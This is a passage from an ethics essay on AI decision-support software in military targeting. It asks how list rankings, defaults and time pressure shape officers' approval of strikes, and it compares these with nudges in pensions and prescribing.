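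The West Point experiment had something like a default, which favored the participants' own answers over the machine's. Participants answered before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer, so following the machine meant changing their minds. On a display of nominated targets, the program's answer comes first, and an officer who disagrees has to act. Answering first may partly explain the cadets' low rate of switching, and an army could copy this order by having officers assess a target before they see its score.

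A default that favours restraint gives little protection against someone who is sure of what he sees. In the Australian experiment, trainees held their fire by doing nothing, yet many of them shot the man with the camera.

Surveys of attitudes can't fill these gaps either. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that officers at the American Army and Naval War Colleges can be sceptical about operating alongside AI. This gives some reason to doubt that soldiers trust machines automatically, but an officer who is sceptical in a classroom may still accept a machine's recommendations in a busy operations room.

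### "Accept, accept, accept"

Accounts from actual operations describe much less resistance. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written about Maven. She described an army artillery targeter who at first doubted the system but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, though he could see little about why the machine had flagged them.

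This is one man's experience at third hand. The summary leaves unclear how many targets he accepted, how many were mistakes, and whether a click ordered a strike or only passed the target to someone else. His change of mind may not be a sign of bias. If he had checked the system's suggestions for weeks and found them good, he had some reason to trust it, just as the Australian trainees had some reason to distrust theirs after seeing a wrong label. But while a good record supports trust in the system as a whole, he couldn't use it to identify which of a day's targets was a mistake, and he could see too little of the evidence to find out.

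The best-known reports concern Lavender, the Israeli program that scored residents of Gaza. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* recounts a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that the Israeli military used Lavender to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input, although it knew that about 10 per cent were false positives. If both figures are right, the program wrongly marked more than 3,000 people. *Black Box Warfare* repeats reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Another reader quotes this passage under Schneier's post and wonders how to reconcile those reports with the experiment's finding of algorithm aversion.

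RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also mentions claims that the human check lasted under a minute. It attributes the haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce and approve many targets, and tired analysts. According to RUSI, the Israeli military replied that the system is only a tool for managing intelligence, which shows correlations in data and does not create targets. RUSI points out that such a tool would still count as decision support. The legal expert Mimran, who has taken part in deliberations about targets, told SIGNAL Media that commanders may disregard the recommendations of Gospel, a related Israeli program that proposes buildings and other structures as targets.

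Researchers disagree about how far to believe the reports of 20-second approvals. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the Washington Post, think the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. Wood and colleagues note that outsiders know about the program mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Those analysts were in a position to know what they and their colleagues did, but they can't establish how long a typical review took across an army.

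The disagreement matters for the bypass argument because it concerns who deliberated, and about what. If operators approved names in seconds, their own judgement had little to do with each strike. If commanders knowingly accepted a certain error rate, they did deliberate, but about the threshold rather than the individual man the strike would kill. Both accounts could be true, since a commander who has approved a threshold gives his subordinates a reason to stop asking questions.

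The accounts from Gaza conflict less with the Israeli experiment than they appear to. Participants in the experiment knew whether information came from a human or a machine, and they discounted the machine. The NZ Herald reports that intelligence assessments sent to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how analysts had obtained the information. A commander who doesn't know that a claim came from software cannot apply the extra caution that the participants showed. The participants also had no quota to meet and were not at war when they answered.

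### Seconds per target

According to GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure the system's capacity, not how many targets officers reviewed or aircraft struck. Human approval means little unless somebody looks at the candidates, so we can work out how much time people would have to do that if the military used the system's full capacity.

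A single reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds per target at 1,000 targets a day, and about 17 seconds at 5,000. With 20 reviewers on duty at all times, each target would get about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time at the lower number and just under 6 minutes at the higher. The headquarters would need 60 people to keep those 20 desks staffed in eight-hour shifts.

| Targets per day | One reviewer (invented) | 20 reviewers (invented) |
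|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 86 seconds each | about 1,730 seconds each |
| 5,000 | about 17 seconds each | about 346 seconds each |

The 17 seconds comes from an invented staff using a different army's software, so its closeness to the 20 seconds reported for Lavender is a coincidence. Still, five times as many targets need five times as many reviewers if each is to get the same attention, and armies don't buy this software in order to hire more staff. Kahn and colleagues mention that the American 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq.

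A reviewer with less time per target may still have more time to think. Drew Cukor recalled that his people spent only 3 per cent of their time analysing data. At that ratio, a 29-minute review would include about 52 seconds of analysis, with the rest spent finding and assembling the evidence. If software now does the assembling, a six-minute review could include more analysis than the longer one did. That depends on whether the software assembles the right evidence, including facts that count against a strike, and on whether the reviewer actually gets the six minutes.

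*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the institute CIGI, is more pessimistic. It contends that human judgement risks becoming a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Nobody has tested this on a targeting display, and the West Point cadets resisted most bad advice when they had 10 seconds or less. But they only had to compare a few shapes with a guide. An officer can't work out whether a man is a fighter, or who else is in his house, by looking at his picture for 10 seconds.

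### The school in Minab

People suspect that software played a part in the strike on the school in Minab partly because of the pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes the Washington Post's report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This figure is weak evidence of how long each target was reviewed, because planners may have examined many of the sites long before the war began.

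American forces were using Maven during the campaign, and press accounts of the Pentagon's investigation point to the outdated entry in the targeting database. But it is not established that Maven or any other program nominated the school, ranked it highly or highlighted it. It is also not publicly known how long anyone spent reviewing the target, what the reviewer's screen showed, or whether anyone had doubts and found them hard to raise.

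Later commentary hasn't settled these points. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026), a September paper about art and explainable AI, places the strike "under AI-accelerated targeting" and describes it as still under investigation. The phrase fits the campaign as a whole, but the paper offers no evidence about how this target was chosen. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing the same month said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Their warning is general and would be reasonable even if no software had been involved in Minab.

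If the database entry was the cause, a different screen layout might have made no difference. A careful officer who read that the site was a military facility would have had a seemingly good reason to strike it, wherever it appeared on the list. More time would have helped only if she had used it to check another source, such as recent satellite images or the analyst's note from 2019. On present evidence, the strike is not an example of a nudge bypassing anyone's reason. It could turn out to be an example of haste, if investigators find that somebody skipped a check that would have revealed the school.

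### What refusing would take

Saghai's requirements for easy resistance concern both a person's abilities and her circumstances. The experiments give some reason to think that soldiers can notice an influence and resist it. Most cadets stuck to the right answer when the AI gave them the wrong one, and the Australian trainees ignored labels freely. But in both experiments the evidence was on the screen, refusing had no consequences, and no superior was waiting. The doubts about real operations are mostly about circumstances like these.

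The artillery targeter could presumably have clicked "reject" as easily as "accept". But he could not see the machine's grounds, so he had no particular reason to reject one target and not the next. He could only have guessed, like Jacob in front of a shelf of blank packets.

Time pressure can also turn a ranking into a filter. Suppose the 20 invented reviewers receive 5,000 candidates a day and insist on spending 29 minutes on each, as they did when there were 1,000. They will get through the top 1,000, and nobody will look at the other 4,000, although no programmer set a cut-off and every candidate is still in the system. If the reviewers try to cover all 5,000 instead, they will have less time for each and less chance to find reasons to refuse. A headquarters has to choose between these, or hold back some of the candidates until it has enough people.

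The difficulty of refusing is probably just as important, and none of the three experiments varied it. Besides the paperwork, an officer who rejects a target may have to answer a superior's questions and may fall behind a quota. The law of armed conflict does not support such an arrangement. As Shereshevsky explains, it permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't attack everything. He imagines a human staff that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If officers need a reason to refuse each one, the permission to attack becomes something like an obligation.

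Fear of blame could push an officer to refuse a recommendation or to accept it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, so an officer in doubt might find it safer to hold fire. But Dobos and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, in which a person who follows a machine's recommendation feels that she shares the responsibility with the machine or with those who authorised its use. A recommendation can also make an officer easier to blame for refusing than for accepting. If she approves a recommended target who turns out to be a baker, she can point out that the system gave him a high score and that her commanders had approved the system. If she rejects a recommended target who kills her comrades the next day, there will be a record that the system was right and she overruled it.

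Kahn and colleagues add that orders can have the same effect as bias. If a headquarters tells its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the staff will approve bad targets however well they understand the software. The people who wrote the instructions are then responsible for the deference, and training individual officers to be sceptical would do little good.

The public does not know whether any army's targeting software makes it much harder to refuse a recommendation than to approve one. An inspector could find out fairly easily by counting the steps each answer requires and asking what happened to the last ten officers who refused.

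### What acceptance rates can show

If militaries published how often officers reject the software's recommendations, outsiders could not safely infer rubber-stamping from a low rate or independent judgement from a high one. Suppose that 15 of the 20 rows on the screen in the invented case are lawful targets and 5 are not. One officer studies whatever evidence she can get, finds the 5 unlawful objects and rejects them. Another distrusts computers and rejects 5 rows at random, which on average removes only 1.25 of the unlawful objects. Both officers have a rejection rate of 25 per cent.

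A high acceptance rate also doesn't show whether officers checked the targets. If the ranking is perfect and all 20 rows are lawful targets, an officer who checks each one carefully and an officer who never reads them will both accept the whole list.

Acceptance rates are more informative when we also know how often the software is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are mistakes, as +972 reported of Lavender, and reviewers accept 98. They rejected only 2, so they let through at least 8 of the 10 mistakes. This would be strong evidence that the review was failing as a safeguard.

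It would still not establish that anything had bypassed the reviewers' reason. They might have read every file closely and believed false records, as may have happened at Minab, or they might have had good evidence in front of them and approved the target without considering it. To tell these cases apart, an army would have to include recommendations it knows to be wrong in training, as Kahn and colleagues did at West Point. If officers have enough evidence to detect the planted mistakes but approve them as readily as the good targets, the evidence isn't guiding their decisions. If they catch most of the mistakes placed far down the list but few of those at the top, the ranking is interfering with their judgment. Varying the work needed to refuse would show how much of the officers' agreement comes only from reluctance to fill in a form.

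Even an officer who passed all of these tests would have shown only that she has good judgment about the targets she reviews. If she has time for 50 of the 250 candidates in her queue, the software's ranking determines which 50 she reviews, and her refusals don't show that this selection took place.

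## Does the justification for benign nudges hold when the choice is to kill someone else?

Even if a headquarters learned from such tests which layouts change its officers' decisions, and in which direction, it would still need a good reason to use one. Thaler and Sunstein justify nudges in pensions and canteens by arguing that a good nudge leaves the people it influences better off, "as judged by themselves".

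This answer assumes that the result falls on the chooser. An employee who keeps the default savings rate has less to spend now and more in retirement. When an officer confirms a strike, the result falls mainly on the people in the building. Even if the officer later judged that the ranking had left her better off, her judgment would do little to justify the ranking.

Enoch concentrates on paternalistic nudges because autonomy is especially central to them. He says in a note that with other nudges "other considerations may take center stage". In a targeting headquarters, the most obvious one is that the choice may kill someone who had no part in making it.

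### A standard that struggles even with pensions

The standard has problems even when the chooser lives with the result. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) starts from the finding that people often form their preferences as they choose. Someone with no settled view about retirement plans may come to like whichever plan is the default. She would then be equally content whether her employer nudged her to save or not to save, so the employer can't use her contentment to decide between the two nudges.

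One way out is to suppose that people have truer preferences than the ones they act on. In Hausman's example, Mary, a borderline diabetic, takes two helpings of chocolate mousse on Tuesday night and regrets it on Wednesday morning. Policymakers can't know which day's preference is really hers, and Hausman doubts that there is always a settled ranking of preferences to find. Guala and Mittone (2015), in *A Political Justification of Nudging*, describe a similar problem with saving. Young Ann wants to travel, and old Ann wishes she had saved. Both have stable preferences, so a government that sides with old Ann is not simply deferring to Ann.

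Sunstein has replied that welfare is what matters in the end, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. Hausman agrees, but thinks this gives up the original standard. He would instead justify nudges by rough generalisations: fruit is healthier than mousse, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. A canteen manager can act on these without knowing each diner's preferences, because nudges are weak, the risk is low, and a diner who wants the mousse can still have it.

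Mistakes that come from false beliefs are simpler. Hausman mentions Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned, which is a mistake by her own standards. An officer who strikes a school because her database lists it as a barracks makes the same kind of mistake, but hers kills someone else.

The standard can still justify a layout that helps officers avoid a clear error like the school, since they presumably want to strike only lawful targets and would judge themselves better off. But an officer may have no settled view on whether killing a probable fighter is worth the risk to the family next door. She might think the strike justified if "approve" was preselected, and be glad of her restraint if "reject" was. Even when her judgement is firm, the standard counts the wrong person's satisfaction. If she felt vengeful, a layout that helped her kill more people would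 leave her better off as judged by herself.

Hausman's generalisations carry over a little better, since "killing civilians is bad" is as uncontroversial as any generalisation about the benefits of fruit. But he also relies on low risk and the freedom to refuse. In a canteen, the person who bears the risk can also refuse, whereas in the headquarters the officer can refuse but the person in the building bears the risk.

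### Nudging doctors for the sake of patients

Doctors are probably the closest civilian parallel, because they choose under professional duties and their choices affect someone else. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. When a doctor ordered an opioid painkiller, the software typically filled in 30 tablets or left the number blank. At half the sites, chosen at random, the researchers changed the default to 10, which lasts most people three to five days. Doctors could still type any other number.

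At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38 to 54 per cent. It also rose at the other sites, where the screen had not changed, from 28 to 36 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the sites, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points and reduced prescriptions by about two tablets on average. Doctors could evidently refuse the default, since nearly half of the prescriptions at the sites that had it were still for more than 10 tablets.

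This default is justified mainly because it protects patients from misuse and overdose, and other people who might get hold of leftover tablets, rather than because it benefits doctors. It may not protect every patient, though. The trial found no significant overall increase in repeat prescriptions or emergency visits. But in an exploratory analysis, the default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points more among patients on the most tightly controlled of these opioids than among those on the others, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. Some patients in the first group may have gone home with too little for their pain.

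A default may also lead doctors to prescribe more than they would otherwise think necessary, as Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*. They report that prescribing fell after one emergency department removed its preset quantity. But they compared only the four months before the change with the four months after, which is weak evidence if prescribing was falling anyway, as it was at the Bronx sites that kept their old defaults.

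Doctors sometimes resent such nudges as an intrusion on their professional judgement. The American Association for Physician Leadership advises managers to explain that the nudges serve doctors' own purposes, including advocating for patients, and suggests designing the nudges with them. An army could likewise involve its officers in designing a targeting display. That would address an officer's objection to being managed, but the people she might strike would still need to know whether the display was any good.

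Nudges can also fail to influence professionals. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, examine a New York trial that encouraged doctors to cut back on diabetes drugs for older patients. The software showed alerts and put the recommended drugs at the top of a list. Prescribing did not differ significantly between the groups after 6, 12 or 18 months, although a small pilot had looked promising. In comments typed beside the alerts, doctors most often said they disagreed with the guideline, and next most often that the alert came at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. They commented on only 1.2 per cent of alerts, so most of their reasons are unknown. When several alerts appeared in one visit, the odds that a doctor acted on a given alert were about a third lower. A targeting display that puts a warning around every school,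 clinic and mosque might likewise make operators less likely to act on each one.

Other nudges for doctors seem to work well. In the meta-analysis *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, patients whose doctors were nudged had 3.3 times higher odds of a documented conversation about the goals of their care, though many of the studies were at risk of bias.

### Nudges for the public good

Some nudges benefit people whom the chooser will never meet. Guala and Mittone point out that the donors' own welfare can't justify nudges towards organ donation. They extend the argument to saving. If many people save too little, younger workers will have to support them, so a nudge towards saving is justified partly because it protects other people from this short-sightedness. Even the "Look right" signs painted on London streets have this kind of justification. Hausman notes that they spare Londoners the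 costs of accidents to tourists.

*Green nudges* (Schubert, 2017) discusses similar environmental cases, in which consumers are encouraged to save energy or choose renewable sources, and observes that researchers have largely neglected the ethics of these tools. If an electricity company makes a green tariff the default, the customer may pay a little more for other people's benefit, but she can leave the tariff if she objects. Donors can also leave a register, so in all these cases the person who would give something up is able to refuse.

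### Towards restraint or towards more strikes?

Guala and Mittone's argument works well for nudges that steer officers away from harming civilians, because civilians suffer for an officer's mistakes. The case is stronger than it is for opt-out organ donation, where people are asked for something they are entitled to keep. An officer who leaves a school alone gives up nothing she was entitled to do. Guala and Mittone think that harm to others may even justify coercion. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, so a blue box around a school only helps officers obey it.

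Preselecting "reject" can also harm people. It may leave a rocket launcher standing, and the people it fires at did not choose that default either. Guala and Mittone call their justification political because it requires arbitrating between several parties' interests. Here the parties include soldiers near the launcher, civilians within its range and civilians who live beside it.

The same reasoning could therefore support steering officers towards more strikes. If stress or distrust of software led officers to spare launchers they should have destroyed, a layout that corrected this would save lives. But somebody would have to show that officers hold back too often and that the additional strikes would hit the right targets.

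This would be hard to show, because the strikes a layout adds or removes are mostly the doubtful ones. If an officer doubts whether a man is a fighter at all, holding fire is usually better. Restraint loses this advantage if she is sure the object is a launcher and doubts only whether it is worth a missile.

According to *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging*, the people who design nudges may be as self-interested and biased as the people they influence. A commander whose superiors count the targets he strikes has an interest in more approvals, and so does a company that advertises the speed of its software. If either claims that a screen layout saves lives by increasing strikes, outsiders should ask for better evidence than they would for a blue box.

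### Who could complain about a bad arrangement?

Critics of nudging usually object on behalf of the person whose choice is influenced. An officer choosing targets has a weaker complaint of this kind than an employee choosing a pension. The employee is saving for her own retirement, so it matters that she weighs the options herself. An officer is not supposed to choose targets by her personal values. The law rules out some targets, and her orders set priorities among the rest. If her commander may order her to strike air defences before supply depots, it is hard to see how he wrongs her by putting air defences at the top of the list.

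She still has some grounds for complaint. She can read an order, question it and refuse it if it is unlawful, whereas a ranking may carry the same instruction without her noticing. If the headquarters hid its policy in a default and she killed a baker as a result, she would have done something she cared deeply about not doing, and other people would hold her responsible. Schubert (2015), in *On the Ethics of Public Nudging*, argues that nudging hardly compromises autonomy but may undermine agency, meaning people's ability to shape themselves over time. An officer who confirms lists for ten years may never develop the judgement she would need when a list is wrong.

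The people a strike may kill have a different complaint from the officer who is nudged. A man in the targeted building gains nothing from her autonomy as such. If she reflects for an hour, consults nobody and approves the strike because she hates his people, she has controlled her own deliberation but still wronged him. He has a claim that the choice to kill him rest on good reasons, such as what he has done, who is with him and what the attack would achieve. A layout that leads her to overlook those facts therefore wrongs him, even if she could easily have resisted it and was grateful for the time it saved.

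The objection that nudges bypass reasoning is stronger for targeting than it is in a canteen. A diner who takes the cake without thinking bears most of the consequences herself and can say she doesn't mind, but an officer choosing a target can't say that on behalf of the man who may be killed.

If the man wants not to die wrongly, he would probably rather face a thoughtless officer with an excellent ranking than a thoughtful one with a poor ranking. But a ranking is excellent only if it reflects the facts about him, so the demand for good reasons shifts from the officer to the people who built the ranking.

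Civilians near a lawful target can have a complaint, as can those whom the software mistakes for fighters. Suppose that row 2 shows a fighter in a flat above a bakery, row 12 shows a fighter alone in a field, and both are lawful targets. An officer who works down from the top strikes the flat. The baker can object that she should have struck the man in the field instead, although the fighter in the flat hardly can.

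### Good on average

Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, argues that nudges tend to succeed or fail at the level of populations. He imagines an employer that changes its default health insurance from Plan A, with low premiums and high costs when someone falls ill, to Plan B, which is moderate on both. The employer can survey its staff and learn that most prefer Plan B, but it can't know what every employee wants. Some employees would do better with Plan A, but this is no objection to the change, because some default is necessary, any default will suit some people badly, and those employees can easily switch.

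A targeting layout can succeed in the same sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers using an old layout wrongly approve 40 of every 1,000 candidates. With a new layout they wrongly approve 25, of which 15 are among the original 40 and 10 are new. The new layout prevents 25 wrong strikes and causes 10 others.

The headquarters should probably use the new layout. Before anyone knows who will appear on the screen, each resident of the town has a smaller chance of dying by mistake under it, and so has a reason to prefer it. This argument fails if the new errors fall mostly on one group, such as men who often change phones, since those men could object in advance that other people's safety comes at their expense. Even when the argument succeeds, it justifies the layout but not the strikes. Gingerich's employer can give a dissatisfied employee a form to change her choice. If a widow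 asks why the army killed her husband, the army can't answer her by saying that the layout prevents 15 wrong strikes in every 1,000 candidates.

Gingerich worries that nudges can make it harder for people to change a default together, because people seldom organise against an arrangement they haven't noticed. Employees who do notice can at least complain to their employer, but the residents of a city under attack have no vote on another country's software and probably don't know what its screens look like. Guala and Mittone see a similar problem in public debt, which is easiest to pass on to people not yet born, who cannot vote.

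The employee can also change her mind later. Someone who saved too little can work for longer, and a patient with too few tablets can go back to the doctor, though both lose something by the delay. Nobody can correct a wrong strike. Holding fire is usually easier to correct, since the same fighter may turn up again tomorrow. When an officer can't tell whether a target is lawful, waiting leaves the choice open, which is a good argument for making refusal the easy answer.

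The argument is weaker when waiting could also kill people. A launcher that is about to fire may kill people within ten minutes, and their deaths would be as final as those of neighbours killed in a strike on it. An ammunition store will probably still be there in the morning. The same default would be wrong for one of them, so a headquarters could make "reject" the default for buildings and leave the answer blank for launchers. Somebody would still have to check that the software had identified the launcher correctly.

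## When is a target's place on a list a reason to strike it?

An officer who can't check an object's identification herself can still go by its place on the list. If Levy is right that a good cue gives people reasons whether or not they notice, she may be responding well when she starts at the top. That depends on whether the program sorts the list so that the objects she has most reason to strike are near the top.

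### What a place in the top 20 is worth

In the invented case, 45 of the 60 flagged objects are lawful targets. Suppose the officer knows this proportion from experience. Before she looks at the order of the list, the chance that any given object is a lawful target is 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1.

Now suppose that the program sorts the list by its confidence in each object, and that 18 of the first 20 are lawful targets. Then 18 of the 45 lawful targets are in the top 20, which is 40 per cent of them, but only 2 of the 15 unlawful objects, or about 13 per cent. A lawful target is three times as likely as an unlawful object to be there. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio, and multiply the starting odds by it:

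3 × (18/45) / (2/15) = 3 × 3 = 9

The odds are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. Counting 18 out of 20 gives the same answer, but calculating with odds separates what the officer learns from the flag (75 per cent) from what she learns from the order (a factor of 3). The order also lowers the chance that an object further down is lawful to about 68 per cent, since 27 of the other 40 are lawful. The order is the sort of cue Levy has in mind, and an officer who gives it that much weight is responding to a reason.

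Suppose instead that the program sorts by ease of attack, putting first whatever the nearest aircraft can hit soonest, and that 15 of the top 20 are lawful. The likelihood ratio is (15/45) / (5/15), which is 1, so a place in the top 20 leaves the chance that a target is lawful at 75 per cent. An officer with the same screen and the same habit of approving the whole page now strikes five unlawful objects instead of two.

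Sorting by ease could push lawful targets down the list, because armed forces hide and defend the things they value, while civilian buildings such as bakeries stand in the open. If only 12 of the 20 easiest objects were lawful targets, the ratio would be a half and the chance that any one of them was lawful would be 60 per cent, which is lower than for a row picked at random.

A good ranking still puts objects at the top when few of the candidates are lawful targets. Suppose that on the next day only 15 of the 60 flagged objects are lawful targets, because the fighters have left or because somebody has lowered the threshold for flagging to get more candidates. The program sorts by confidence as well as before, so a place in the top 20 still has a likelihood ratio of 3. But the odds that a flagged object is a lawful target now start at 1 to 3, so they rise only to 1 to 1 for the top 20, and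 half of those objects are not lawful targets.

| How the program sorts the list | Lawful among all 60 | Lawful in the top 20 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a top-20 object is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence | 45 | 18 | 3 | 90% |
| By ease of attack | 45 | 15 | 1 | 75% |
| By ease of attack, with civilian objects easier to hit | 45 | 12 | 1/2 | 60% |
| By confidence, on the bad day | 15 | 10 | 3 | 50% |

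### Confidence in what?

In the example, sorting by confidence put 18 lawful targets in the top 20, but a real program might not do as well. A legal researcher interviewed by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, points out that a lawyer might take "confidence" to mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, while a programmer means an estimate of how likely the program is to have labelled an object correctly, for instance as a tank. The difference is small for tanks, since almost all of them belong to armies. But a program may label an object as a lorry with 99 per cent confidence when the lorry is carrying flour. Sorting by that kind of confidence puts the clearest pictures first, whether or not they show lawful targets.

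In *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, a doctoral thesis in law, Klonowska (2026) draws on 16 interviews, mainly with American and Dutch practitioners, and concludes that confidence scores do not translate directly into legal concepts of doubt. The scores also annoy the people who have to use them (one section is headed "Just Tell Me if it's Right"), and some militaries have therefore experimented with setting a threshold in advance so that fewer users reject the system.

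A threshold simplifies the screen by hiding differences between objects. If the officer sees only that 20 objects passed, she can't tell one that scored 99 from one that barely qualified, and the best she can do is give each the group's average chance of being a legitimate target. A threshold chosen to keep users happy might also be sensible, but only by coincidence, because the number of wrongful strikes played no part in choosing it.

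### Counting the score and the rank

Suppose the screen shows a score beside each row. The officer has learned that nine in ten objects with scores like these are lawful targets, so she begins at 9 to 1. She then notices that the object is in the top 20, remembers that this triples the odds, and arrives at 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. But the program sorted the rows by score, so once she knows the score, the rank adds nothing, and she should have stayed at 90 per cent. If she makes this mistake for all 20 objects, she will expect fewer than one to be unlawful to strike, when she should expect two.

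If the program also prints high scores in red and she counts the colour, she reaches 81 to 1, or nearly 99 per cent. Few officers would do this arithmetic, but the danger is that a number, a position and a colour feel like three pieces of evidence rather than one.

People can also repeat the same evidence to one another. In Levy's example, the order for a CT scan is evidence only if the doctor who gave it had examined the patient. Suppose an analyst sends the officer an object marked "confirmed". His word should raise her confidence if he looked at recent images, but if he confirmed the object because it was third on the list, he is only repeating the ranking. Four people may approve a strike when none of them has looked at anything except the score.

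An outdated record could have the same effect. One was reportedly behind the strike on the school in Minab, which killed at least 157 people according to CIGI. There is no evidence that a program ranked the school. But if a program had ranked it high because of the old database entry, a commander who checked the rank against the database would have found that the two agreed. That agreement would not have been a further reason to strike, because both relied on the same entry.

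### What a confident ranking leaves out

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A program's confidence that it has found a weapons store, however high, does not show whether civilians live nearby.

Suppose that 6 of the 18 lawful targets in the top 20 are in crowded streets, where any available attack would do excessive harm, but only 3 of the 27 lawful targets further down are. This is quite possible, because armies watch cities closely and a program may well assign the highest confidence to objects that many sensors have seen. The officer may then attack 12 of the top 20 objects and 24 of the other 40, which is 60 per cent of each group. Compared with the list as a whole, a place in the top 20 triples the odds that an object is a lawful target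 but doesn't change the odds that she may attack it.

The score also doesn't measure whether a target is worth attacking. A program may give a high score to a military lorry that has been stuck with a broken axle since the spring.

A designer could combine everything into one number, but the officer would then find the rank harder to interpret. Suppose the program multiplies the chance that it has identified an object correctly by a value that headquarters assigned. A man who may be a senior commander, with a chance of 50 per cent and a value of 10, scores 5. A lorry identified as an ammunition lorry, with a chance of 95 per cent and a value of 4, scores 3.8. The man ranks above the lorry, even though there is a 50 per cent chance that he is somebody else.

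This may be a sensible order in which to investigate them, since finding out about the man matters more, but it is a terrible order in which to strike them. An object's place on a list can be a good reason to look at it first without being any reason to attack it. A screen with an "approve" button on every row makes it easy for the officer to treat a reason to look as a reason to attack.

### Lists that serve somebody else's purpose

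In Parmer's canteen example, the diner could abandon her rule of thumb if she suspected the Wellness Guru of arranging the food for profit. Parmer ends with a more troubling case, in which nobody suspects anything and everybody reasons well. A grocer puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and the less profitable ones by the tills, and many customers take the first snack that is good enough. Parmer stipulates that the profitable snacks are worse, that prices are about the same and that the grocer's profit is no reason for a customer to buy anything.

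Each customer judges whether the snack is acceptable and would leave it on the shelf if she saw a reason to. By Parmer's standards, she may be reasoning well. But she buys the worse snack because the grocer wanted her to, and he relied on her good sense to get her to do it. Parmer calls this manipulation, and adds that it works better on people who are content with how they choose, since they don't want to stop themselves. He thinks the grocer leaves customers' self-guidance intact but undermines their autonomy in some other respect.

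A company could likewise order a target list so that officers approve more strikes per hour. It would put the objects that officers approve fastest at the top, perhaps because they are of a familiar type and have short files. An officer might check each one carefully, find it acceptable and never reach the slower cases below, where a strike would have achieved more or endangered fewer people. Training the program that orders the list on officers' past clicks would be worse, because it would then favour whatever officers tend to accept, including their habitual mistakes, and its acceptance rate would rise as a result.

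Parmer also notes that layout can change what people have reason to do. A customer already holding an adequate snack may be right not to walk back for a slightly better one. Likewise, an officer who has sent her only aircraft to the target on row 3 may have good reason to keep it there when she finds a better target on row 12. If the two targets had swapped rows, she would have had good reason to send it to the other one.

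Unlike the grocer's profit, speed can be a reason for the officer too. If a launcher is about to fire, she wants to see it first, so a list that puts urgent targets at the top serves her own purpose. Ordering the list to increase the number of strikes is harder to defend. A commander may want more strikes because he expects them to wear the enemy down, but that is a reason to look for more good targets, not to hit any particular object.

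Telling officers what a list is for would help, just as knowing the Guru's motives would help the diner. An officer who learns that the list is ordered by speed of approval can see that a target's rank was never evidence that striking it is lawful. She should then return to her earlier confidence of 75 per cent, though in practice she may not.

### What seems reasonable to a commander

Lawyers assess many targeting decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided. The standard does not appear in the Geneva Conventions, but international courts use it, especially to judge whether civilian harm was excessive. They have usually connected it with personal attributes such as military training and combat experience. In an earlier essay, the Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), Klonowska argues that this is too narrow, because whether a decision is reasonable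 also depends on the software, procedures and policies around the commander.

She gives the example of computer-vision software that searches thousands of photographs and shows analysts only the few in which it detects a military missile vehicle. The commander may reason impeccably about those few. She writes that people can in principle ignore recommendations, but that a rapid stream of them creates a sense of urgency and makes ignoring them feel risky. She also suggests that a system offering several courses of action is more likely to make people reflect than one that gives a single answer.

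It isn't clear which of these the officer with 20 rows has. She has 20 objects to compare, but if she treats each row as a separate question with "approve" already selected, she has received 20 single answers. A screen that offered "strike", "wait" and "look again" for each object would come closer to what Klonowska recommends.

Klonowska makes the larger claim that algorithms are changing "the very essence" of reasonableness. It is easy to accept that software now affects what a reasonable commander would conclude, because commanders have always depended on maps and reports that other people made. But for the standard itself to have changed, courts or armies would have to excuse decisions they would once have condemned, and the essay cites no such case.

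Suppose an officer strikes a building because of its rank on a list that her headquarters mistakenly certified. A court might find that she acted reasonably on the information she had, but the building's rank would still have been no reason to strike it, and the people inside would still have been killed. If people ask only whether the officer acted reasonably, they may never ask whether the list was any good. Klonowska expects outsiders to find the second question hard to investigate, because the relevant information includes everything the algorithm used, which they can't access.

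Her thesis proposes that commanders have their own duty to actively question whether it is reasonable to rely on a system in a specific situation, and to manage its uncertainties. This is a better standard than good faith, but it is only fair if commanders can find out what they need to know.

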